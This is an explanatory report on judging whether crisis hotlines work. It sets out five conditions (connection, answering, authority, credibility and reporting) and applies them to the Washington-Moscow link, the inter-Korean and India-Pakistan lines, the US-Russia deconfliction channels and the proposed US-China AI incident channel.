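# How to tell whether a military or AI crisis hotline works

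## What a crisis hotline is and what it takes for one to work

A crisis hotline, or crisis channel, is a communication link that governments or militaries agree on in advance for exchanging urgent messages. It is usually meant to keep an accident or a misread move from growing into a war. A hotline can carry written text instead of phone calls, as the best-known one, between Washington and Moscow, has done since 1963. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm.

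A hotline can pass every test its operators run and still go unanswered in a crisis. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set one up in 2008. In autumn 2020 the top US general, Mark Milley, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not stage a crisis with China before the election. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call on the same line. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, attribute the difference to how Beijing saw the two situations, not to the equipment.

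Governments began building crisis hotlines after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war while exchanging letters through their embassies. *In Case of Emergency*, a History.com article, reports that the Americans needed more than 12 hours to process one 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and by then a second had arrived. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger, and *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) quotes the ambassador recalling that his staff could only pray the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The United States proposed a direct link that December (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The Soviet Union accepted in April, the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and the Direct Communications Link (DCL) went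 into service on 30 August. Its designers worried most about an unwanted war, which might start if a government mistook an accident or an unauthorised act for an attack and had no quick way to ask. The strategist Thomas Schelling, who had suggested such a link in 1958, thought it could also help governments agree on limits once a war had begun, and end it.

### Kinds of channel

The DCL connects heads of government, and its designers meant it only for emergencies. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, count 13 agreements that followed between 1966 and 2018, many of which work at other levels. Defence ministry lines, such as the 2008 US–China Defense Telephone Link (DTL), connect senior defence officials. The DTL is less direct than its name suggests, because under the procedure Fortune (2023) describes, one capital requests a joint call or videoconference and the other has 48 hours or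 more to respond, though nothing stops the officials from talking immediately.

A notification centre handles routine business. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), one in each capital, staffed day and night to send and receive the notices that arms-control agreements require. A deconfliction line links military commands whose forces operate close together. Officers use it to keep their aircraft apart, as American and Russian officers did in Syria.

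A dialogue is a series of meetings with nobody on duty between them, so it is not a hotline. The two are easy to confuse because governments tend to announce them together. The September 2026 agreement includes both a communication channel for AI incidents and an "AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits. A good meeting of the dialogue is not evidence that anyone would respond on the channel.

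What counts as good performance depends on the kind of hotline. Miller separates lines for managing a crisis that has already reached top leaders from lines for keeping an incident from getting that far. Months of routine traffic on a deconfliction line count as success, whereas silence is normal on the DCL and isn't evidence of whether the line works. The two Koreas use their link daily for routine matters in calmer periods and interrupt it when tension rises.

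### Five conditions, and one invented call

A working channel needs connection, answering, authority, credibility and reporting. Following a single call shows what each one means and why none can replace another. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous system that loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. Suppose it is an unmanned boat that stops obeying its operators at 02:00 and will reach a Chinese patrol ship at about 04:00.

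*Reporting* is the first step. News of the incident has to reach the officials who run the hotline soon enough for them to pass it on. The boat's operators may mistake the problem for a software fault and spend two hours restarting things before they tell anyone. During those two hours, the line to Beijing works and a Chinese officer is sitting next to it, but nobody in Washington knows there is anything to say. In another of Ruhl's scenarios, the trouble starts in a third country's civilian AI laboratory, so the news has much further to travel.

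Suppose instead that the Pentagon hears by 02:20 and sends a message. *Connection* means that the equipment carries the message from one end to the other. If a satellite terminal is down, the attempt fails at this stage, however willing the people at both ends are.

*Answering* means that a person at the other end receives the message and acknowledges it. The signal can arrive even if the office is empty. Fortune quotes Kristen Gunness, an analyst at the Rand Corporation, recalling an American call to China during an incident in March 2009: "No one answered. It just rang."

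In the invented case, a duty officer in Beijing writes back at 02:30 that the message has arrived. The officer cannot promise that the patrol ship will hold its fire, and needs permission from above to contact anyone who could. The missing element is *authority*, which means that an official who can speak or decide for the government engages in time. In this case the deadline is 04:00, but the terms of the DTL allow a response two days later.

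Even if a general with the power to decide reads the message at 03:00, the hotline still needs *credibility*, which means that the general understands the message, knows it is genuine and takes it seriously. But Washington would also claim a malfunction if it were testing how close a drone could get to a Chinese ship. A general who thinks this is a test may order the ship to fire, even though all the equipment worked and everyone answered. The channel has worked if the general believes the message and replies at 03:10 that the ship will keep its distance.

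Because the call needs all five conditions, modest weaknesses add up. If each condition held nine times in ten, and the failures were independent, the call would succeed only 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Figures gathered on quiet days would still overstate the success rate in a crisis. As Miller observes, governments reach for a hotline at moments of extreme tension and distrust, when an official is least inclined to take a call or to believe it. This largely explains how a line can pass its tests and then go unanswered, since an ordinary test message checks only two of the five conditions, connection and answering, and does so on a calm day.

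A channel that meets all five conditions can still make a crisis worse. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the DCL to warn President Lyndon Johnson of a clash that would end in "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The line worked in the sense of the five conditions, because the message arrived, it came from the top of the Soviet government, and Johnson took it seriously. The conditions do not cover whether the two leaders used the line well.

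### Announced, installed, tested, used

Ruhl points out that saying one is willing to have a hotline, setting it up and using it are separate steps. Testing is a fourth, so a channel can be in any of four states, and even specialists lose track of which one it is in.

India and China agreed in 2010 to set up a hotline between their leaders. Ten years later, Miller found that the two governments had quarrelled over the details and that the line was apparently still pending. Walker and Facini (2022), in *Atlas of Crisis Communications*, nevertheless include it among the hotlines that connect the two countries, but their source is an April 2010 news story about the plan to set it up. *Call Me Maybe*, a study of hotlines by the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, also treats the two powers as already connected. The line may have come into service since Miller wrote, but a news story about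 the plan is not evidence that it did. Walker and Facini are more cautious about a hotline on terrorism that India and Pakistan agreed to after the 2008 Mumbai attack, saying it is unclear whether it ever came online.

Announcing a hotline is not evidence that it meets any of the five conditions. Installing it makes connection likely, and a test can confirm that the line connects and, if a person replies, that the other side answers. According to DW's *Ukraine war* (2023), the first test message Washington sent over the DCL was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox, followed by the ten digits. That test could show whether the machine in Moscow printed what the Americans had typed, but not whether a Soviet premier would get up at night to read a message.

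Only use in a real crisis provides evidence about all five conditions, and only for that kind of crisis. The DCL has been used more than most hotlines, but two of its three official functions, controlling escalation and ending a war, have never been tested in practice, as the defence scholar Desmond Ball observed in a passage that Taylor and Bean cite.

Channels can also return to an earlier stage. Israel and Russia set up a line in 2015 to avoid incidents over Syria, but by 2022 Walker and Facini judged that communication on it had effectively stopped. Any statement about a channel's status therefore needs a date. As far as outsiders could tell, the US–China channel for AI incidents was still at the first stage in early December 2026. The Vietnamese newspaper Hà Nội Mới reported in *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* that neither government had announced whether the channel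 was operating.

### When silence is deliberate

The 1963 memorandum does not require Washington or Moscow to use the DCL. Taylor and Bean argue that a hotline can convey a message even without a conversation, as when one government ignores another's call. This argument has some merit. Rinaldi (2024), in *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, interprets China's reluctance to use hotlines as a calculated approach to the risk of escalation. When the Chinese defence ministry turned down the February 2023 call, it said that the United States had not created "the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, and Washington almost certainly understood the message.

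A caller who hears nothing cannot tell whether the other side is displeased, nobody is in the room, the terminal is broken, or the leaders have not yet decided how to respond. Freeman and McFarland think the last of these is common in Beijing, where officials will not talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Meanwhile, the caller's message about the runaway boat has not been delivered.

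In the rest of this report, a deliberate refusal therefore counts as a failure of the channel in the crisis where it happens. If the caller is told of the refusal, as in February 2023, the channel meets the answering condition but fails the authority condition. If the caller gets only unexplained silence, the channel fails the answering condition. Calling a refusal a failure does not imply a judgement about the motive, but the remedy depends on the motive, because a spare satellite dish won't help if a minister does not want to talk.

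Cases in which nobody calls should be classified separately. In March 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake, and according to *Call Me Maybe*, the hotline between the two countries reportedly went unused while Pakistan prepared to strike back. Nobody refused a call, and the equipment may have been working. The news may have reached the wrong officials, or the officials who had it may have preferred another channel. Published accounts of such cases seldom show which explanation is right.

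### Why outsiders know so little

Governments do not have to report their hotline traffic, and most treat it as secret. *Call Me Maybe* notes that neither Washington nor Moscow has ever released an official list of when they used the DCL, and Taylor and Bean describe certified public transcripts as extremely rare. This secrecy causes confusion about basic facts. The historian Bernd Greiner told DW that the two sides had used the original telex link for tests but never in an acute crisis, yet the declassified record of June 1967, which Miller cites, contains about twenty messages. Greiner also said "we don't know" whether the two capitals had used the hotline over the war in Ukraine.

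The hotline cases that become public are unlikely to be a fair sample. *Call Me Maybe* takes its base rates from the messages of a single war, in 1967, and classes about 86 per cent of them as crisis management, 5 per cent as threats and the rest as mixed or unclear. These percentages don't show how much one message can matter. Five per cent of some twenty messages is one message, presumably Kosygin's warning, after which a fleet moved. With China, the public record may instead be biased towards failures, because the stories of unanswered calls come largely from current and former American officials, who have reason to complain in public, while a call that went well may leave no trace.

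Even if every archive were open, there would still be the harder problem that nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. Comparing countries that have hotlines with countries that lack them doesn't solve this, because two governments whose relations are improving are more likely both to sign a hotline agreement and to settle their next dispute peacefully. Hotlines and peace would therefore go together even if the lines had no effect. Testimony doesn't settle the question either. Caspar Weinberger, then US defence secretary, called the DCL "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, but he had no crisis without it to compare. Perhaps the most suggestive single case dates from 28 December 1984. According to *Call Me Maybe*, the Soviet Union used the DCL that day to warn Washington of a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg and came down in Finland. The study finds little historical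 evidence on the episode, and nobody knows what the Americans would have done without the warning.

An experiment could stand in for the missing comparison. *Call Me Maybe* proposes a wargame that randomly assigns teams to a nuclear crisis with a working hotline or to the same crisis with the hotline out of order. Its researchers knew of no such game, and players who know they are in a game may not act as a president would. Checking the five conditions is much easier. A clerk at either end can record whether a message arrived, how long the acknowledgement took and who came to the phone, without knowing what would have happened if there had been no hotline.

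## Whether the line carries a message

Connection is the easiest of the five conditions to check, and the DCL has the longest record of such checks. Its operators have exchanged test messages every hour since 1963, and former staff, engineers and hobbyists have described its machinery in detail.

### The 1963 design

The memorandum of June 1963 provided for two circuits. The main one was a telegraph cable from Washington under the Atlantic to London, then through Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Thacher (1990), in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*, a study for the US Army War College, gives its length as 4,800 miles. The circuit was full duplex, so both ends could transmit at once. The second was a radio circuit through Tangier, in Morocco. Technicians used it to coordinate their work, and it would carry the leaders' messages if the cable failed (Arms Control Association,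 *Hotline Agreements*).

The negotiators preferred text to speech because a written message leaves a record and gives the receiving side time to translate it and consult before answering. Each government writes in its own language and the other side translates, so each terminal needed teleprinters (typewriters that print what someone types at the far end) in two alphabets. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history on the blog Electrospaces, Washington sent four sets of Latin-alphabet machines to Moscow in July 1963 and received four Cyrillic sets in August. They printed 66 words a minute. At that speed, Khrushchev's long message of October 1962 would have taken about 45 minutes to print, and it would still have needed translation from Russian.

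Neither government wanted to reveal its own cipher technology to the other, so they chose a machine that a Norwegian firm sold commercially for about $1,000. A teleprinter encodes each letter as five on-or-off signals, which can be written as ones and zeros. The cipher machine compared these with random ones and zeros from a paper tape, sending a 1 where the two differed and a 0 where they matched. If the letter was 10110 and the tape read 01101, the machine sent 11011. The receiving machine compared 11011 with an identical tape in the same way and recovered 10110. Nobody can break this cipher as long as the tape is truly random and the operators never use it twice.

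The difficulty is getting the same tape to both ends. Each country made the tapes for the messages it would send. Couriers took them to its embassy in the other capital, and embassy staff delivered them to the terminal there, so the link depended on embassies as well as cables. If one government had expelled the other's diplomats, the tapes might have run out while the cable still worked.

### Satellites, fax and e-mail

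In September 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline* attributes the decision to concern about whether the link was reliable and would survive. The United States provided a circuit through Intelsat, a commercial system whose satellites each stay above a fixed point on the equator. The Soviet Union provided another through four of its Molniya satellites, which follow long elliptical orbits, so the American ground station at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had to change satellites every four hours. Messages no longer had to cross third countries. Engineers tested the new circuits for almost four years before the link switched to them in January 1978. They kept the cable as a backup and shut down the Tangier radio circuit.

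A 1984 agreement added fax machines, which could send maps, charts and handwriting and were much faster than the teleprinters. Published figures range from 6 to 40 seconds a page, whereas a teleprinter needed more than four minutes for 300 words. The operators again ran old and new equipment side by side, and retired the teleprinters only in 1988. Since January 2008 the leaders' messages have travelled as e-mail over a dedicated computer network, which uses two satellite links and a fibre-optic cable. The operators discuss the equipment with each other on a separate chat channel.

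### The hourly test

The Pentagon sends a test message every even hour and Moscow sends one every odd hour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Line* (1985), the American messages had included the rules of golf, the rules of the National Football League and an essay on chili, and the Soviet messages had included passages on ancient water-lifting machines and 17th-century Russian hairstyles. The Americans also send Shakespeare and Mark Twain, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*.

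Both sides have agreed to keep test messages free of anything political or controversial. In the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*, a former operator says the aim was to work the equipment hard without sending propaganda or giving offence. The rule probably also helps avoid confusion, since a pointed passage on a line reserved for emergencies could leave the recipients unsure whether it was only a test. Obscure texts are good practice for translators. Soviet translators, for example, had to make sense of the rules of golf, a game their country did not play.

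A test message passes through the same cipher equipment and circuits as a real one, so a readable text confirms that the machines work and the keys match. In the first exchange, in August 1963, the Americans could not decipher Moscow's message, and *In Case of Emergency* reports that technicians had to make mechanical adjustments at both ends. When a circuit fails, the operators switch to one that works and resolve the fault with their counterparts over the service channel, which was the radio circuit in 1963 and is now chat. In 2013, The Moscow Times found that eight technicians and eight linguists kept the Fort Detrick station running around the clock and exchanged written messages with the Russian operators every day.

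Hourly tests check the line 8,760 times a year. Even if none of these checks fails, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If each check fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a year without failures is (1 − *p*) to the power of 8,760. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/8,760, or 0.034 per cent, so this is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. It corresponds to about three hours of failure a year.

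The calculation overstates the hourly test's ability to catch short outages and understates its ability to catch long ones. A ten-minute fault at a random moment has only a one in six chance of falling on the hour. A longer break in both directions shows up within an hour, so the 03:00 test would reveal a cable cut at 02:10. But each direction is checked only 12 times a day, so if Washington's transmitter alone failed just after 02:00, the tests would not reveal the fault until 04:00.

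The hourly tests also check only the link between the terminals, not whether messages reach the leaders. The 1963 memorandum made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. When the first Soviet message of the June 1967 war arrived, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon and not, as he had assumed, in the White House. Almost four years of successful tests had not revealed his mistake, and he had to order an improvised connection during the crisis. Outsiders know even less about the Soviet end. The terminal was supposed to be in the Kremlin, but the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev once told American journalists that it was across Red Square, in the Communist Party's headquarters.

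### Breaks in the line, and what a backup is worth

Thacher collected press reports of breaks in the original link. A Danish bulldozer driver cut the cable west of Copenhagen in April 1965, and a manhole fire in Rosedale, Maryland, knocked out a circuit the following month. A Finnish farmer ploughed through the line, a Soviet freighter severed it when it ran aground in Denmark, and a thief supposedly stole 20 feet of cable without knowing what it was. Other breaks occurred when high winds blew down a microwave terminal and when a technician took a switch out of service for maintenance.

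Few of these reports give the length of the outage. A newspaper reported that the Maryland fire interrupted the line for an hour. The former operator who spoke to the U.S. Army confirmed the Finnish farmer story and said that staff quickly restored communications. TIME's *DIPLOMACY* adds that static and bad weather sometimes disabled the early hotline. The governments had released no full reliability statistics when Thacher wrote, so the list includes only outages that reporters happened to hear about.

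All these breaks were local accidents. A second path protects well against those, because a bulldozer in Denmark can't damage a radio relay in Morocco. If two paths each work 99 per cent of the time, each is down for about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 1 per cent of 1 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

That figure holds only if the paths fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each path's downtime comes from something that disables both at once, such as a power cut at the terminal. The link would then be out for about nine and a half hours a year instead of 53 minutes. A third path with the same weakness would only reduce this to 8.8 hours, almost all of it from the shared cause. Once there are two paths, finding out what the circuits have in common is more useful than buying another circuit.

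The DCL's engineers evidently understood this. The Soviet Union built a second Intelsat ground station near Lvov, far from the one outside Moscow, because of the severe winter weather. The United States has backup terminals at the White House and inside Raven Rock Mountain, the Pentagon's reserve command post. But some channels that look separate share the same satellite paths. According to Thacher, the NRRCs were using the hotline's paths in 1990. The telephone link between the two presidents uses them too, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. Multiplying the failure rates of these three channels, as if they were independent, would badly overstate the chance of getting through.

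It is hard to tell from the published figures how well the whole link performs. Thacher calls the satellite system 99.9 per cent reliable, which would allow almost nine hours of downtime a year. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* puts the Fort Detrick station's availability above 99.97 per cent, or less than two hours and 40 minutes of downtime a year, but that figure covers only one ground station.

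### What peacetime tests leave out

A year of perfect tests puts an upper limit on the line's failure rate only for days like the test days. Even a second year of tests in quiet conditions would not limit the failure rate during an attack. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) points out that armed forces fully expect to attack enemy communications and draw up plans to do so. Such attacks could damage a hotline even if nobody aimed at it.

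Cyberattacks are hard to test for because an intruder who wants to cut the line in a crisis has every reason to leave it alone until then. The hourly test messages would keep arriving on time until the attack. Jamming, in which a hostile transmitter drowns out a satellite signal, also leaves no trace on days when nobody is doing it. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics over a wide area. The two American ground stations for the satellite circuits were in neighbouring states, Maryland and West Virginia, so one pulse could have reached both. A competent attacker would look for a way to disable several circuits at once, so the chance of losing them all can't be calculated as if each failed independently.

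Specialists who examined the link in its satellite years did not expect it to survive a nuclear war. Miller quotes a 1983 warning from a Harvard group that the link might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". Ball (1991), in *Improving Communications Links between Moscow and Washington*, concluded that it was inadequate for controlling escalation or ending a war. Thacher called the systems then in use "strictly pre-attack". All these judgements predate the 2008 upgrade, and public descriptions of it mention faster messaging and new fibre but not protection against attack.

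Ball and Thacher both proposed dedicated satellites, with high-frequency radio that adapts to changing conditions as a backup. Ball would also have added mobile ground stations, which are harder to target, and Thacher suggested shielding the existing links against electromagnetic pulse. The radio backup would have restored an improved version of the kind of circuit that the two governments gave up in 1978.

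Operators can test some of this in peacetime. They can switch off a satellite circuit to see whether the cable takes over, and engineers can expose a terminal to a simulated electromagnetic pulse. These trials show how particular components fail, which the hourly test messages do not, but nobody can rehearse the combination of failures that a war would bring.

### CATALINK

CATALINK is a proposed hotline meant to keep working in those conditions. *Last Chance* (2020), a workshop report by the Nautilus Institute and two partner organisations, described it as an addition to existing hotlines, built for "radical simplicity" with as few components as possible. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, now leads the project.

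The design has three parts. A leader would type a text message on the Puck, a small device used only for this purpose. The Broker would then choose a route for it. In *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023), the message travels over normal links when these are available and otherwise over a wireless mesh network, in which stations relay each other's traffic so that messages can be routed around gaps. The network would use several frequency bands, so that losing one need not cut off all communication. Heads of state would exchange encryption keys in person, and the plan includes regular testing and training.

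In 1963 the two governments distrusted each other, so they bought their cipher machines in Norway. With CATALINK, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), each state would instead build its own devices from open-source plans, using suppliers it trusts, and could inspect all the code. The system would also link all the nuclear-armed states, whereas most existing hotlines connect only two.

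In theory, the mesh network would address the DCL's main weakness, because it adds routes that need not share a satellite or a ground station. But the design also introduces shared points of failure. Messages from a Puck pass through a Broker whichever route they take, and an error in the common code could affect every country's devices at once. The institute tries to prevent such errors by keeping the code very short and using mathematical proofs that the hardware and software do what their designers intended. Such proofs can rule out many programming errors, but they can't establish how many relay stations would still have power after an attack.

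CATALINK does not yet carry messages between leaders. In May 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology had prototype code online and support from the Swiss and German foreign ministries, but it was still looking for governments to back the system. It says that most nuclear-armed states, and ideally all, would have to take part. At the London workshop that Wehsener and Mishra report on, participants suggested starting more modestly by updating the terms and equipment of existing hotlines, particularly the one between the Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries.

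## Whether someone answers a scheduled call

The simplest way to check that a hotline is answered is to call at agreed times and note whether anyone picks up. Several pairs of hostile governments do this, some to discuss business and others only to confirm that somebody is there.

The schedule determines how soon a caller learns that the other side has stopped answering. When the two Koreas are in contact, their liaison officers speak at 9:00 and 17:00. If the North stopped answering at a random moment, the South would find out after 6 hours and 40 minutes on average. This is because there is a one in three chance of the North stopping in the eight hours between the calls, when the average wait for the next call is four hours, and a two in three chance of it stopping in the sixteen hours overnight, when the average wait is eight. With one call a week, the average delay would be three and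 a half days.

### The two Koreas

One line connects the two Koreas' liaison officials, and others connect their militaries. An ordinary liaison call is brief. The officials confirm that they can hear each other and ask whether the other side has anything to pass on.

North Korea has stopped answering South Korea's calls four times since 2016. It cut the lines in February of that year, after the South shut down the factory park the two countries ran at Kaesong, and restored them in January 2018. In June 2020 it cut them again over leaflets activists were sending across the border. According to TRT World's *Koreas restore cross border communications, seek improved ties*, the two leaders had exchanged letters for about three months before the lines reopened at 10:00 on 27 July 2021. The North answered for about two weeks. According to TRT World's *Two Koreas restore hotline despite North's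 missile tests*, it then refused to exchange messages because of the South's annual military drills with the United States, and resumed in October. In April 2023 it stopped answering both the liaison and the military lines. North Korea answered for about four of the nearly eleven years between February 2016 and December 2026.

The silence that began in April 2023 has continued. On 22 October 2026, SGĐT's *Hàn Quốc kêu gọi Triều Tiên khôi phục liên lạc quân sự* reported that the direct military channels had not reopened and that the two sides communicated mainly through public statements. The channels remained closed even though South Korea had made some conciliatory moves. It stopped its propaganda broadcasts across the border in June 2025, and the North stopped its own.

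The South Korean army now uses loudspeakers and warning shots instead to send messages to North Korean soldiers at the border. The two governments disagree about where the Military Demarcation Line, the border set by the 1953 armistice, runs, and the army responds this way when North Korean troops cross the line as the South draws it. In October 2026 Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called the warnings and shots provocations and threatened to move more weapons to the border, according to The Korea Times' *Unification ministry urges N. Korea to halt armistice violations* (2026). Seoul replied by asking for a communication system at the border.

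A month earlier, on 21 September, a mine had injured three South Korean soldiers in the demilitarised zone. South Korea and the UN Command concluded that the North had planted it deliberately, and the North called their findings a fabrication. Yonhap's *UN urges inter-Korean hotline revival as DMZ tensions grow* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, then urged the two sides to reopen their channels, including the military ones. A hotline would have let the two armies ask each other about the mine before they made their accusations in public, though it would not have settled who planted it.

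### India and Pakistan

A hotline connects the directors general of military operations (DGMOs) of the Indian and Pakistani armies. Walker and Facini date the line to 1971 and say it had a reputation for being unreliable and "noisy" before a reported upgrade to optical fibre. In 2026 the DGMOs were speaking once a week, usually on Tuesdays, according to The Indian Express' *Two meetings in last 3 months*.

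The officers sometimes argue. TRT World's *Pakistani and Indian military commanders trade barbs over border shelling* describes a call during a period of heavy firing in Kashmir after September 2016. Pakistan's DGMO accused Indian troops of deliberately shooting civilians, and his Indian counterpart replied that his troops fired only in response to Pakistan's support for infiltrators. Each army then published its own account of the call. The call still met the answering condition, because both officers came to the phone and heard the complaint. TRT World called such conversations rare at the time, so the weekly routine of 2026 did not exist then.

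The line had its hardest test in May 2025. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir in retaliation for an attack that had killed 26 tourists, and the two countries then fired missiles and drones at each other's military bases. Sources told the Indian Express that the DGMO hotline was the only channel operating between the two governments during the crisis. India says that Pakistan's DGMO called his Indian counterpart on the afternoon of 10 May and that they agreed to stop firing at 17:00 Indian time.

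The whole exchange took place between two Tuesdays, so a weekly Tuesday call would have missed it. It mattered that each officer could reach the other without waiting for a scheduled call.

It is uncertain how much credit the hotline deserves. Pakistan thanked the United States for facilitating the ceasefire, while India rejects any outside role in its disputes with Pakistan. In Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), India's former chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, says that Pakistan asked for a ceasefire and India kept it waiting because India wanted to achieve its military objectives first and had already planned more waves of strikes. He also said that India meant to deliver the final strike in any escalation, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’* (2026). A government with that aim has a reason to answer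 a call promptly but delay its reply. If India did this, the hotline met the answering condition, and the delay should be assessed under authority.

India and Pakistan kept using the line after the ceasefire. TRT World's *Military officials of India, Pakistan to discuss next steps as ceasefire holds* reported that India sent a hotline message on Sunday about violations the previous day, which Pakistan denied, and that the two DGMOs were due to speak at noon on Monday. The ceasefire held through a delay to that call, which the Indian army later said would take place in the evening, according to TRT World's *India, Pakistan military chiefs' talks set for Monday evening, Indian army says*.

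Indian officials do not think the weekly call is enough. The Indian Express's sources said the two countries still had no established way to manage a crisis, and that Delhi was considering a back channel under civilian control. Yousaf (June 2026) reported in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* that serving officials from both countries had joined unofficial talks on crisis communication.

### The Ukraine line and the Syria line

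The United States and Russia set up a deconfliction line on 1 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine. It connects the US European Command in Germany with Russia's National Defense Management Center. The Independent's *Hello?* quotes the Pentagon spokesman, John Kirby, as saying the Americans knew it worked because "when we tested it they did pick up the other end". A defence official told The Washington Times (2022) that staff were on duty every day, at least on the American side.

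Nine months later, an American official said that the line had carried only one call apart from tests. Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far* reports that the United States made this call to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. A Russian speaker on the American side placed two test calls a day. If the tests followed that schedule from the start, the line had carried about 540 of them by then.

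If the Russians answered all 540 test calls, the true rate of unanswered tests is probably below 0.6 per cent, by the same calculation as for the DCL's hourly tests. But one answered call about a real problem is very little evidence that they would answer others. Even if they would answer only one such call in twenty, the first would have a 5 per cent chance of being answered.

The line may have worked even though it was rarely used. The Pentagon set it up to prevent accidental clashes in or near NATO territory, and a senior official said it was not an "all-purpose complaint line". Officials had earlier named a Russian missile crossing NATO airspace as a possible reason to call, but neither side used the line on 15 November 2022, when a missile killed two people in Poland. NATO thought a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably caused the blast, so Washington may have seen no reason to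 call.

The line over Syria was much busier, because American and Russian aircraft flew in the same airspace. American officers reported 10 to 12 calls a day in August 2017, according to The Wire's *As Syria War Escalates, US and Russian Military Hotlines Get Increasingly Busy*, and 15 to 20 a day by October, according to The Washington Times (2017). The callers were usually colonels. As the front lines moved closer together, generals occasionally joined in, Military Times' *US increases use of deconfliction hotline with Russia* (2017) reported.

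Ground forces got their own line that summer. Robert Hamilton, the US Army colonel who first directed the American end, describes it in *Russian and American De-confliction Efforts in Syria* (2018). A senior officer who specialised in Russia worked with four interpreters in Kuwait, and they reached the Russian headquarters in Syria by telephone and e-mail. Callers gave notice of operations that might bring the two sides' forces too close together. Members of the team told Protothema that the calls were "very cordial, very professional" (*How one phone line keeps US & Russia from fighting in Syria*, 2017).

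In September 2017 Russian strikes near the Euphrates wounded ten fighters from the Syrian Democratic Forces, a militia that the United States supported. American advisers were embedded with the militia, and the Americans used the line to warn that another strike could lead to direct combat with US forces. The two sides then met in person and agreed to extend the boundary between their areas down the river to the Iraqi border. Hamilton credits the line with preventing an escalation. He ran the American end, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the order of events supports it.

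The same channel did not prevent an attack in February 2018. Syrian government forces and Russian mercenaries crossed the agreed boundary to attack an SDF headquarters, and the American response killed dozens to hundreds of them. Hamilton thinks Russian commanders probably approved the attack or knew about it in advance. A deconfliction line can keep two forces from clashing by accident, but it offers little protection when one wants to test how the other will react.

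Reports conflict on how long the Syria line lasted. Walker and Facini listed it as discontinued in July 2022, but in November of that year Reuters described it as far more active than the Ukraine line. Recent evidence about the Ukraine line is also scarce. Reuters' *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026) reports that Washington and Moscow agreed in February 2026 to restore high-level military talks, but such talks do not show that anyone still answers the twice-daily test.

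The Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, said in October 2026 that Russia and NATO as a whole have an emergency channel and use it when necessary (Ramazanov, 2026, *В МИД рассказали о канале экстренной связи между Россией и НАТО*). A month later, the American envoy Jared Kushner said that Russia and NATO would need emergency hotlines after the war (Kommersant, 2026, *Кушнер назвал необходимыми горячие линии между Россией и НАТО*). Kushner may want something better than the existing channel, or he may not think much of it. Neither man said how many calls had been made.

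### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The NRRCs have the most routine work of any channel in this section. The American centre opened in the State Department on 1 April 1988. According to the department's *NRRC Watch Center*, the centre's staff work in three eight-hour shifts a day, follow written procedures and always include an officer who reads Russian.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 1988 agreement requires each side to announce any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the date, launch area and impact area. Another agreement, published by the U.S. Defense Department, requires 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year.

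When a Russian launch notice arrives, a communications officer hands it to a watch officer, who translates it and drafts a cable, according to a State Department transcript on the blog Brandt's Random Government Press Releases. After a superior reviews the cable, the watch officer sends it to the Pentagon's command centre and other offices. Each notice therefore gives staff practice in the steps that an urgent message would need. At the time of the transcript, the American centre sent more than 7,000 treaty notifications a year, or about 19 a day, although Russia was only one of the governments it dealt with.

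This practice proved useful on 11 September 2001. Time reported that normal military communications with Russia were down after a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon. American forces were moving to a higher state of alert, which Moscow could have mistaken for preparations to attack. The NRRC link still worked, and the Americans used it to tell the Russian defence ministry that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

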